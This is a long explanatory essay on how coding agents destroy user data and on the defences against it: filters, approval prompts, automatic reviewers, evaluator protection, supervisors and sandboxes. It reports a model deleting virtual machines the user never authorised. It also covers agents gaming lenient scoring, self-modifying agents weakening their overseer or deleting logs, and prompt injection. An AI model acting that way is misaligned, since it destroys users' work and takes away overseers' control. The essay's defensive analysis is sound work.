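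OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports that suspicion. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without that prompting and more independently. The score for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, fell to 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI warns that scores for older models can vary between cards, as GPT-5.5's did, so small differences mean little. It doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the cautious prompting in the July comparison, which makes the drop hard to interpret.

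A model can get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing, so the July card adds a second score for finishing the task without overwriting anything it shouldn't. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on it. If the two scores cover the same tasks, Sol kept the user's data safe but didn't finish the task in 39% of cases. OpenAI makes these tasks deliberately difficult, but a user who saw only Sol's avoidance score of 0.83 would overestimate how well it did.

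The length of the session matters even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models were given long records of earlier work and asked to undo their own changes while keeping the simulated user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the ordinary test, preserved the user's work in only 8% of these cases. GPT-5.5 preserved it in 57% and reverted exactly the right changes in 52%. Despite this large improvement, an agent is still a poor choice for undoing its own changes after a long session with a user.

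These tests measure whether a model respects edits in a shared workspace. None closely resembles the accident that destroyed Matt Shumer's files, and a model could pass them all and still expand `$HOME` wrongly.

### Replaying real sessions

OpenAI also has a broader check, in which a new model continues real coding sessions from inside the company that have been cut off partway. Another model simulates the tools' responses, so nothing real gets deleted, and a monitor grades the severity of the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

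GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's real use of the model, but it describes the absolute rates as low. It suspects the increase is partly caused by Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use a lot.

In one example of that persistence from the internal monitoring, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, which the user had never mentioned, without asking. Its commands worked as intended, killing the machines' running processes and forcibly removing Git worktrees, which are working copies of a project. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

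The replay is more realistic than a constructed test, but not perfectly realistic. When OpenAI showed a model pairs of real and replayed sessions and asked it to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also says its internal traffic differs from outside use, so the results are a weak guide to what happens on customers' machines.

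In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. It tested this in browsing and professional computer environments, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier Codex results. All of these figures are also OpenAI's measurements of its own models, so a Claude Code user can't use them to predict what will happen.

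### Small rates and many commands

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88% on OpenAI's test. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the progress but noted the remaining 12%. That figure is not the chance that an ordinary command does damage, because OpenAI deliberately puts the user's data in the model's way for the test, whereas many commands in a normal session only read a file or run a program.

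The real rate per command must be far lower, but agents run many commands. Suppose one command in 100,000 destroys something it shouldn't, and a developer's agent runs 200 commands a day for 250 days a year. Neither number is a measurement. The table also shows what happens if a better model halves the rate.

| | Commands per year | Destructive commands expected at 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 200,000 |
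|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A company with 1,000 developers | 50 million | 500 | 250 |
| A million users | 50 billion | 500,000 | 250,000 |

If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* commands is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. For the single developer, this gives 39% a year at the first rate and 22% at the second. Real failures probably cluster, since an agent that is mistaken about the state of the disk may issue several bad commands in a row. Clustering would make a year without loss more likely, but it wouldn't change the expected totals in the table.

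A rate this low is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it was below one in 100,000, a tester would have to see about 300,000 independent commands without a failure. And if a better model halves the failure rate but people run twice as many commands, the expected number of losses stays the same.

Average failure rates also don't measure the size of each loss. Suppose 99 out of 100 failures take ten minutes each to repair and the other destroys a year's work, or about 2,000 hours. A new model that avoids 50 of the small failures halves the failure rate but saves its users a little over eight hours, and the 2,000-hour loss still happens.

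## Why do instructions, command filters and approval prompts miss it?

Most harnesses try to stop a destructive command before it runs. The user can tell the model what not to do, and the harness can check each proposed action against a list of rules or ask the user for permission. Many failures occur because these steps all happen before anyone knows what the command will do to the disk.

### Written instructions

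Users often keep standing instructions in a text file in the project, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, and the harness adds the file's text to the prompt. An instruction like "never delete anything outside this folder" may make the model less likely to write a command that does so. If the model writes one anyway, the instruction can't stop it from running, because the instruction never reaches the shell or the kernel.

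Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of them. One agent wrote that it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The instruction was no longer in the model's prompt in 28 reports, some of which are among the 38.

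This happens because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every command and its output use up some of that space. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a data folder but leave `2019` alone because it's the only copy. Two hundred commands later, the summary might include only that the agent is tidying the folder and has removed the duplicates. The warning about `2019` is then missing from the model's input, and a better model wouldn't have it either. A harness can add the project's rules file back after each summary, but that doesn't restore a warning the user typed into the chat.

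Another 21 reports involve prompt injection, in which the model obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in a file, web page or other text the agent reads.

Controlled tests of rules files are scarce. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents small programming tasks with and without a one-page file of rules. Three of the agents also faced traps, such as a shortcut that would destroy data. A separate program, the gate, blocked forbidden requests regardless of what the model had read. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked all five. Five attempts are far too few to show whether the file helped.

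The file did cause one clear problem, because two of its rules conflicted on the test tasks and Dhuri hadn't noticed. One told agents to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the other told them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex followed the first rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the second, and their scores fell only a little. Each rule added to such a file can create another conflict.

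Written rules are still worth having. They take minutes to write and can express wishes that are hard to turn into a filter, such as "ask me before you change the database layout". They may also work much of the time. In all five runs without the rules file, one agent in Dhuri's test used an access token it had found in the project. In the five runs with the file, no token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs are too few to show how reliably the rules work.

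### Rules for tools and filters for commands

A harness can enforce path rules in its built-in file tools, but those rules don't cover the shell. If a rule stops the built-in tool from reading a password file, the agent can often read the same file with a shell command. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 reports.

Most harnesses therefore also compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. A match can allow the command, block it or refer it to the user. In 52 reports, the filter failed because it checked the command's text and not its effect. Many commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden ones is never complete.

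The same command can also have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The project's Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, which could be only the `build` folder in one project and the source code and Git history in another. A filter that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

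Wu and colleagues tested an agent on 102 tasks in which the user asks it to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With no safeguard, 71.6% of the tasks ended in damage. CARE, a checker that applies fixed rules to the command and passes unclear cases to a language model, reduced this only to 69.6%. It did better on SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, where it cut harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 15.0%.

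Zhong and colleagues also compared the default rules of six harnesses. The middle columns of the table cover only the built-in file tools.

| Harness | Files inside the project | Files outside the project | Shell rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks before writing | asks | about 150 |
| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reading, refuses to write | 120 |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | 10 |
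| Gemini CLI | asks before writing | refuses | 75 |
| Cursor | allows | allows | none |
| VS Code Copilot | asks before writing | refuses | 122 |

The vendors disagree about what is safe. Copilot's built-in tools can't touch anything outside the project, while Cursor's can do so without asking. The number of shell rules a vendor supplies is a poor guide to overall protection. Cursor supplies none but runs shell commands in a sandbox by default, whereas Claude Code's sandbox is optional. Users can add their own patterns in all six products, though in Cursor these can only allow commands.

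Part of the table is already out of date. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Dhuri notes that Google has announced it is moving Gemini CLI's consumer users to a different program, Antigravity CLI.

Stricter defaults also cause problems. In 130 reports, a fixed policy either allowed too much for the task or blocked legitimate work. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

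Filters are good at stopping commands that somebody has already identified as dangerous. They're fast and consistent, and a model can't argue its way past them. Claude Code's deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts, and by default it still asks before running dangerous `rm` commands in that mode. A rule like this might have saved the Reddit user whose clean-up command ended in `~/`. Filters can also reduce the number of prompts. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that allow routine commands, such as ones that only list open pull requests (proposed code changes), and that block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them.

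### Approval prompts

When a rule requires approval, the harness pauses and shows the user the proposed action. The user can usually allow it once, allow all similar actions or refuse. In 80 of the reports, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by turning on a mode that skips approval prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision.

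In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in `../foo`, a file just outside the current directory. The command `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` would do this, but Codex asks the user to approve a longer script that checks that the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and then searches the file for both words. Codex also offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` edits files in place, a user who chooses this answer to change one word also approves later edits to other files.

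Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Previews of the changes are common for file edits, where the effect is already fairly clear.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users have got used to approving and no longer pay attention. That's plausible, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. If 930 out of 1,000 prompts are for harmless commands, a user who judges every prompt correctly will also approve 93%. To tell whether users are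 paying attention, we need to know how often they approve dangerous commands.

Anthropic had a research firm test approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

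Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The lower stakes may explain some of the poor score, but not why it fell as sessions got longer, as you would expect if testers were getting used to the prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found similar evidence in code review. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code itself. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. This isn't proof either, because some reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good. Reviewing a finished change is also a different job from approving a command.

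Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can do almost anything. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex without a sandbox or prompts.

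Even so, the user knows best what they wanted. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans give people more to disagree about, so attention may not explain the whole gap, but users are clearly not approving plans by reflex. If GPT-5.6 Sol had needed to ask before deleting virtual machines 5, 6 and 7, a prompt listing those numbers would have given the user a good chance of stopping it. Prompts are most useful when they're rare and show plainly what will be lost.

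### Automatic reviewers

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic introduced reviewers that replace the user at most prompts. A separate model receives the proposed action and some of the conversation, and decides whether the action may run. If it refuses, the agent gets the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user. The table draws on OpenAI's *Auto-review*, on Trębacz and colleagues and on Anthropic's accounts of auto mode. An action is "overeager" if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

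| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to other tools | most shell commands, web access, file changes outside the project |
| Doesn't review | actions the sandbox already permits | file reads, edits inside the project with built-in tools |
| Receives | user's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their outputs | user's messages and tool calls |
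| Overeager actions missed | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 17% of 52 real cases |

The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better.

OpenAI's reviewer checks only a small part of what an agent does. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Running most actions without review is convenient for the user, but it means the reviewer never examines a command that deletes files the sandbox lets the agent write. Most of the harm that Zhong and colleagues could locate was inside the project.

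Anthropic's reviewer covers more shell commands but receives less information. The company withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also withholds tool outputs because they may contain injected instructions. As a result, the reviewer often can't check the facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. For commands such as `git reset --hard`, Anthropic now gives the reviewer the repository's status, which shows whether there is uncommitted work to lose.

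On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

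Auto mode did far better than the human testers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they had been shown, and its performance didn't fall in longer sessions. Anthropic's figures from real use also suggest that auto mode does better, but they are harder to interpret because they cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

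Wu and colleagues tested auto mode independently, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with a harmful tool and in 14.8% of the SABER tasks. Anthropic supplies neither model, so these percentages don't describe the product as its customers use it. But the weakness would remain with a better model, because the reviewer can read a harmful script in the tool call if the agent writes it during the session, but gets only the command that runs it if the script was already in the project.

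To fix this, Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the agent's environment, records the changes and reports them to the reviewer before they become permanent. With the same agent and reviewer models inside Claude Code, damage on the harmful-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

The report also reduces false alarms. Each harmful task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In a version outside Claude Code, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. The authors were testing their own system, on tasks designed around the weakness it addresses. They disconnected the network for the tests because Caper can't take back anything that has already left the machine.

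## What changes when the agent can rewrite its own code?

The safeguards around an agent are mostly files. The user's rules are in a text file, the command filter's patterns are in a settings file, and the code that displays approval prompts is part of the harness. An agent with root can usually write to these files, and so can change its own safeguards. It might do this without a bad motive, since a coding agent that runs into a bug in its own harness may fix it as it would in any other program.

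Some researchers have built agents that rewrite themselves on purpose, and have had to work out how to keep control of the results.

### Code, stored instructions and weights

An agent can modify itself by editing the source code of its harness, which includes the loop, the tools and the fixed parts of the prompt. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describe research systems that work this way.

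Everyday products are more likely to let the agent edit its configuration and stored instructions. Besides rules files and permission settings, these include

- memory, the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next;
- skills, folders of instructions and scripts that the model can load for a particular kind of task;
- hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as when the user submits a prompt.

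*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, improves its own skills in a loop, and Codex maintains a memory across sessions. Neither feature requires the agent to change the program that runs it.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are much harder for an agent to change. An agent that reaches its model over the internet doesn't have a copy of them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers changes both to the weights and outside the model, and describes those outside the model as typically faster and easier to reverse. Restoring an old text file takes a second, whereas producing new weights takes a training run. None of the self-improving systems described below changes its model's weights. Zhang and colleagues left weight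 changes to future work, and Robeyns and colleagues expect that they would increase the risks.

### The self-improvement loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. A coding agent can't produce such proofs in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. Their system keeps an archive of agent versions, which starts with one agent that has a shell tool and a basic file editor. The system then repeats five steps.

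1. Choose a parent. A controller, which the agents can't edit, picks a version from the archive at random, favouring versions with high scores and few children.
2. Propose an edit. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and suggests a new feature. It then receives this suggestion as an ordinary programming task, with its own source code as the project.
3. Run the child. The edited copy is a new agent, and it runs in a sandbox with a time limit.
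4. Score the child. It first attempts ten programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it goes on to a larger set.
5. Keep or discard it. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the controller discards it.

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, uses the same rule for choosing parents in a later system and writes it out as a formula. The chance of choosing a version is proportional to

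σ(10(s − m)) / (1 + c)

where s is the version's score, m is the mean of the three best scores and c is the number of children the version already has. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 0.45. A version that scores 0.50 and has four children gets 0.62/5, or about 0.12. A version that scores only 0.35 but has no children gets 0.27, so the controller is about twice as likely to choose it.

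This means weak versions can still lead to better ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

That run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The best version solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original agent could only replace whole files. One of its descendants gained a tool that replaces a single exact passage and reports an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. The tool also makes accidental overwriting less likely, although the researchers selected for higher scores rather than safer edits.

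Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one poor edit held back later versions.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent has a similar loop, but the best version so far always makes the next edit. Robeyns and colleagues define "best" with a formula that also rewards low cost and speed:

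U = 0.5 × (share solved) + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time are measured per problem, and an attempt that runs out of time loses half its value. The score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a best of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model use. It was 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Each task is worth two percentage points, so chance probably explains some of this variation.

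Both results partly reflect how much the first versions could be improved. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a minimal agent. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a five-minute limit lowered the early scores, and much of the initial gain came from making the agent faster and cheaper. Rewriting the harness made little difference on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where the underlying model was already strong.

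### Two systems from 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent decides what to edit. Earlier self-modification loops based each edit on a single failed attempt. This one can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

Seeing a second failure might help the agent find a fault in its harness. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. After the agent fails that task, a random guess finds the faulty part one time in ten. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only three of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, a random guess among the three succeeds one time in three. The advantage disappears if the failures have different causes.

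Changes to the harness alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. When Liu and colleagues connected the finished harness to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%. These figures can't be fairly compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, because the models are different and the Qwen agent already scored 50.8% before any self-modification.

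Ganesan's Infinity Machine is a research agent that one person runs from a laptop and a cloud account. It consists of a kernel, which the agent can't write to, and a "genome" of prompts, tools, skills and memory, which it can propose to change. (This kernel is part of the harness and has nothing to do with the operating system's kernel.)

The system has produced some new research results, but its self-improvement has achieved very little so far. It wrote four lessons for itself from the notes of 16 runs, including one against repeating searches covered in earlier notes. The lessons raised its score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and made no difference on another, where it already had a perfect score. They also doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected them. Ganesan reports that every discovery came from the original genome and that there is no evidence yet that the system improves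 itself on these problems.

### What can go wrong

An agent that breaks its own file editor, or the code that contacts the model, may lose the tools it needs to fix the mistake, whereas one that breaks a web application can read the error message and try again. This does little harm in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the controller discards the broken child and the parent is still in the archive. Someone with a single installed copy of an agent has no working version to return to unless they kept an older one.

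The fault can also take a while to appear. A Python program normally keeps using the code it loaded when it started, so an agent can ruin its own source file and keep working until the next restart. For the same reason, an agent that tests an edited tool by calling it may be testing the old version. Robeyns and colleagues instruct the overseer, a second model in the Self-Improving Coding Agent, to step in when it sees the agent doing this and tell it to test the new version separately.

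A bad stored instruction may cause no error. Suppose an agent deletes a folder named `cache`, sees that the program rebuilds it, and writes in its memory that folders with this name are safe to delete. Three weeks later, on another project, `cache` holds the only copy of some downloaded records. The harness loads the note and the agent deletes the folder. The harness will load the note again in every later session, unlike a warning typed into the chat.

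In the Infinity Machine, each lesson has an ID, a confidence level and references to the runs that support it. That makes it easier to trace a bad lesson and remove it without losing the good ones.

Self-modification can also weaken safeguards without anyone intending it. The overseer in the Self-Improving Coding Agent runs every 30 seconds by default and can send the agent a message or cancel its work. But the overseer's code is in the codebase that the agent edits. An agent trying to cut costs might run the overseer every ten minutes instead, and benchmark scores would not drop unless a task needed closer supervision. An agent clearing disk space may also delete gigabytes of old logs as junk, and nobody could then reconstruct what it did.

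Selecting versions by score creates a further problem when the score is a poor measure of what people want. Under the Self-Improving Coding Agent's formula, these two agents are equally good:

| | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up immediately | 0% | $0 | 0 seconds | 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Does useful work | 60% | $4 | 240 seconds | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50 |

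No version in the published run behaved like the first agent, but a loop that relied on this formula alone would not favor the second agent over the first.

In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one version earned a perfect score without solving the underlying problem. Ganesan counted four cases in which agents working on research problems exploited lenient scoring, usually within a single round. In two of them, the agents had described the loophole in their reports or notebooks before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading an agent's notes takes little effort, but it only works as a check when the agent writes down what it did.

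### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The main defence is to keep the programs that score the agent where it can't change them. In the Infinity Machine, the kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive of versions and the spending limits. The agents run in containers with a read-only system disk and, by default, no network. The containers don't include the kernel's files, and the kernel keeps its own record of tool calls instead of relying on the agents' reports.

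Before it accepts a change to the genome, the kernel applies several checks.

| What the kernel checks | Rule |
|---|---|
| Edited files | only files in the genome, and no more than 12 |
| Protected files | identical to the originals, byte for byte |
| Scores on two sets of tasks, one of them held out | neither may fall by more than 0.03 |
| Cost | at most 1.5 times that of the current version |
| Gain in score | if above 0.3, a person must review the change first |

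Held-out tasks are tasks the system sets aside for testing and doesn't use to develop the change. They help reveal an edit that works only on familiar problems.

The versions that improve most are held back because their gains may come from a flaw in the scoring. If one edit to a prompt raises a score from 0.60 to 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1, such a flaw is a likely explanation. The archive also lets the operator return to an earlier version if a change passes every check and still turns out badly.

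The host should enforce these limits, because an agent with root in the guest may be able to change any that are set there, such as a read-only mount of the evaluator's files. Not sharing those files with the guest is better still. The host can also receive copies of the guest's logs as the guest writes them, so that deleting the originals doesn't erase the record. These protections depend on the agent being unable to escape from the guest to the host.

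A protected evaluator can still be wrong. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent wrote the scoring for a problem about sorting networks, which are fixed arrangements of comparisons that put numbers in order. Fewer comparisons are better, but the agent reversed the scale. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's tests, an auditing agent and an independent checker all missed the mistake. Write protection can't help here, because it preserves the scoring whether or not it is correct. Scoring a few known solutions and checking that the better ones scored higher would have exposed the error.

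There is little evidence about how well the containment works. Zhang and colleagues used sandboxes, time limits and limited network access, kept a history of every change, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They did not use the resulting agents in real development environments. Robeyns and colleagues rely on the overseer and on a web interface where people can watch the agent work. They point out that safety tests could help decide which version makes the next edit, but their benchmarks measured ability, cost and speed. Neither paper tests its safeguards, for example by introducing a deliberately faulty version to see whether anything stops it.

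Ganesan's kernel rejected a real change because of its cost, so at least that check has worked once. Ganesan saw no agent try to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but didn't search the logs systematically for such attempts and so can't say how often they occur.

### Write protection for everyday agents

Most users of coding agents don't want the agent to redesign itself, so they can block writes to its settings. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists this among its mandatory controls. The rule covers configuration files, hooks and skills anywhere, including inside the workspace. It also rules out approval prompts for such changes, so a user has to edit the file by hand to change a setting.

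NVIDIA's guidance is stricter than most advice about agents, but the strictness is justified because rules files influence every later session and hooks often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wrote the guidance to defend against prompt injection, not ordinary model errors, but a small mistake in one of these files can also have lasting effects.

Git hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example just before a commit. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent in one of its sandboxes can change these scripts, and that in a directly shared workspace the changes appear on the host immediately. Suppose the agent adds a hook that empties `~/cache` before each commit. That folder is disposable in the sandbox, but when the user commits from the host, the hook empties the `cache` folder in their real home directory.

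Codex protects some of these files by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the folders `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` and everything inside them stay read-only, even when the sandbox lets the agent write to the rest of the project. This also stops the agent from committing its work without permission to go beyond the sandbox, because a commit normally has to write to `.git`.

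OpenAI's *Permissions* explains how users can protect other folders. These lines from a custom profile make the project writable but keep `.devcontainer`, which holds settings for a development container, read-only:

```
[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".devcontainer" = "read"
```

The more specific rule takes precedence. OpenAI recommends basing a new profile on a standard one, because a profile based on the standard workspace settings keeps `.codex` protected unless the user overrides it. The documented defaults don't list `AGENTS.md`, a rules file that usually sits in the project's main folder. Following NVIDIA's advice fully means protecting that file too.

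Full-access mode removes the sandbox and these protections. OpenAI's own Codex setup uses a separate requirements file that allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes. Such a file is useful only if the agent can't edit it, so it needs to be in force before the agent starts.

### Restoring an agent that can't start

People who give an agent root in a VM may turn off the harness's sandbox because they expect the VM to provide isolation. Doing so also removes the write protection for the agent's settings. To recover from a bad edit, they need a supervisor, a program on the host that starts the agent, checks that it works and restores an older version if it doesn't. The supervisor and its stored copies of the agent must be out of the guest's reach.

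Suppose the agent's files are in `/opt/agent` on the VM, and this launcher starts it:

```
#!/bin/sh
cd /opt/agent
exec python3 main.py
```

The agent tries to create its own copy of Python, so that system updates can't interfere with it. The command fails, but the agent misses the error message and changes the last line of the launcher to `exec /opt/agent/venv/bin/python main.py`.

Nothing happens at first, because the agent is already running. That night the VM restarts after an update, and the launcher stops because the new Python program doesn't exist. The repair would take one line, but the agent can't make it because the model can't receive the error message until the harness is running.

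A restart service inside the guest would only run the same broken launcher again, and an agent with root could have damaged that service as well. The supervisor on the host can do better:

1. It waits 60 seconds for the agent to respond. When nothing happens, it restarts the VM once in case the fault was temporary.
2. After a second failure, it copies the faulty files and the error message to the host, so that a person can inspect them.
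3. It replaces `/opt/agent` with the last version that passed its tests.
4. It starts that version and asks it to run a command and edit a file in a scratch project.
5. If this fails too, it stops and alerts the owner.

The supervisor needs that final limit because the agent's code may not be the cause of the failure. If the model provider has an outage, every version will fail, and a supervisor without a limit would go back through the archive rejecting good versions.

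Testing an edit before it goes live is safer. The agent can edit a copy of its code, and the supervisor can start that copy in a second VM and install it only if it passes the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine requires a child agent to run and still be able to edit code, which is a sensible minimum. In this case, that test would have exposed the broken launcher while the old version was still working.

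Restoring `/opt/agent` undoes only the changes in that folder. An agent with root might also have removed a system library that every version of the agent needs. The supervisor then has to restore the guest's whole system disk. The user's project should be on a separate disk, or the restore will erase recent work.

None of these tests would catch the bad note about `cache` folders, because an agent with that note in its memory still starts normally and edits code well. Someone has to read what the agent has written to its memory to find the note.

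## What does a sandbox around the agent's shell block?

A sandbox around the shell, unlike a command filter, limits what a command can do no matter how the command is written. The kernel enforces the limits whenever the command, or any program it starts, tries to open, change or delete a file. A sandbox needs no separate machine and adds only milliseconds of delay. It protects files outside the workspace well but does very little to protect those inside it.

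### How the kernel confines a process

A new process inherits the user ID of the process that started it, along with any extra restrictions, and it can't remove those restrictions. A harness can therefore set limits once, just before it starts a command, and they apply to that command and every program it starts. Linux has three main ways to do this.

Mount namespaces change which files a process can see and write to. Linux builds its tree of folders from mounts, each of which attaches a filesystem, or part of one, at some path. A mount namespace is a separate set of mounts for one group of processes, so a folder can be writable for the user's editor and read-only for the agent's shell. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates such a namespace and starts a command in it. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex uses it to make the whole filesystem read-only, put the writable folders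 back on top and cut off the network. For a project in `/home/ana/app`, a simplified version looks like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.git /home/ana/app/.git \
      --unshare-net \
      make test
```

Later lines override earlier ones, so the project is writable but its Git history isn't. Bubblewrap sets up this view of the filesystem when the command starts. As Zhong and colleagues point out, exposing another folder after that requires recreating the sandbox, so a build that unexpectedly needs one fails before the folder can be added.

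Landlock restricts what a process may do with files without changing which files it sees. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions it may carry out in each, and the kernel refuses the rest. Writing to a file and removing one are separate rights, so Landlock can let an agent edit files in a folder without letting it delete them. But many editors save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one, which requires the right to remove files. An agent without that right could still erase a file's contents.

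A process can add more Landlock restrictions but can't remove existing ones. A rule for a folder applies to everything inside it, and the versions in common use have no simple way to exempt a subfolder. This may be one reason Codex, which protects `.git` inside a writable project, now uses Bubblewrap by default and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

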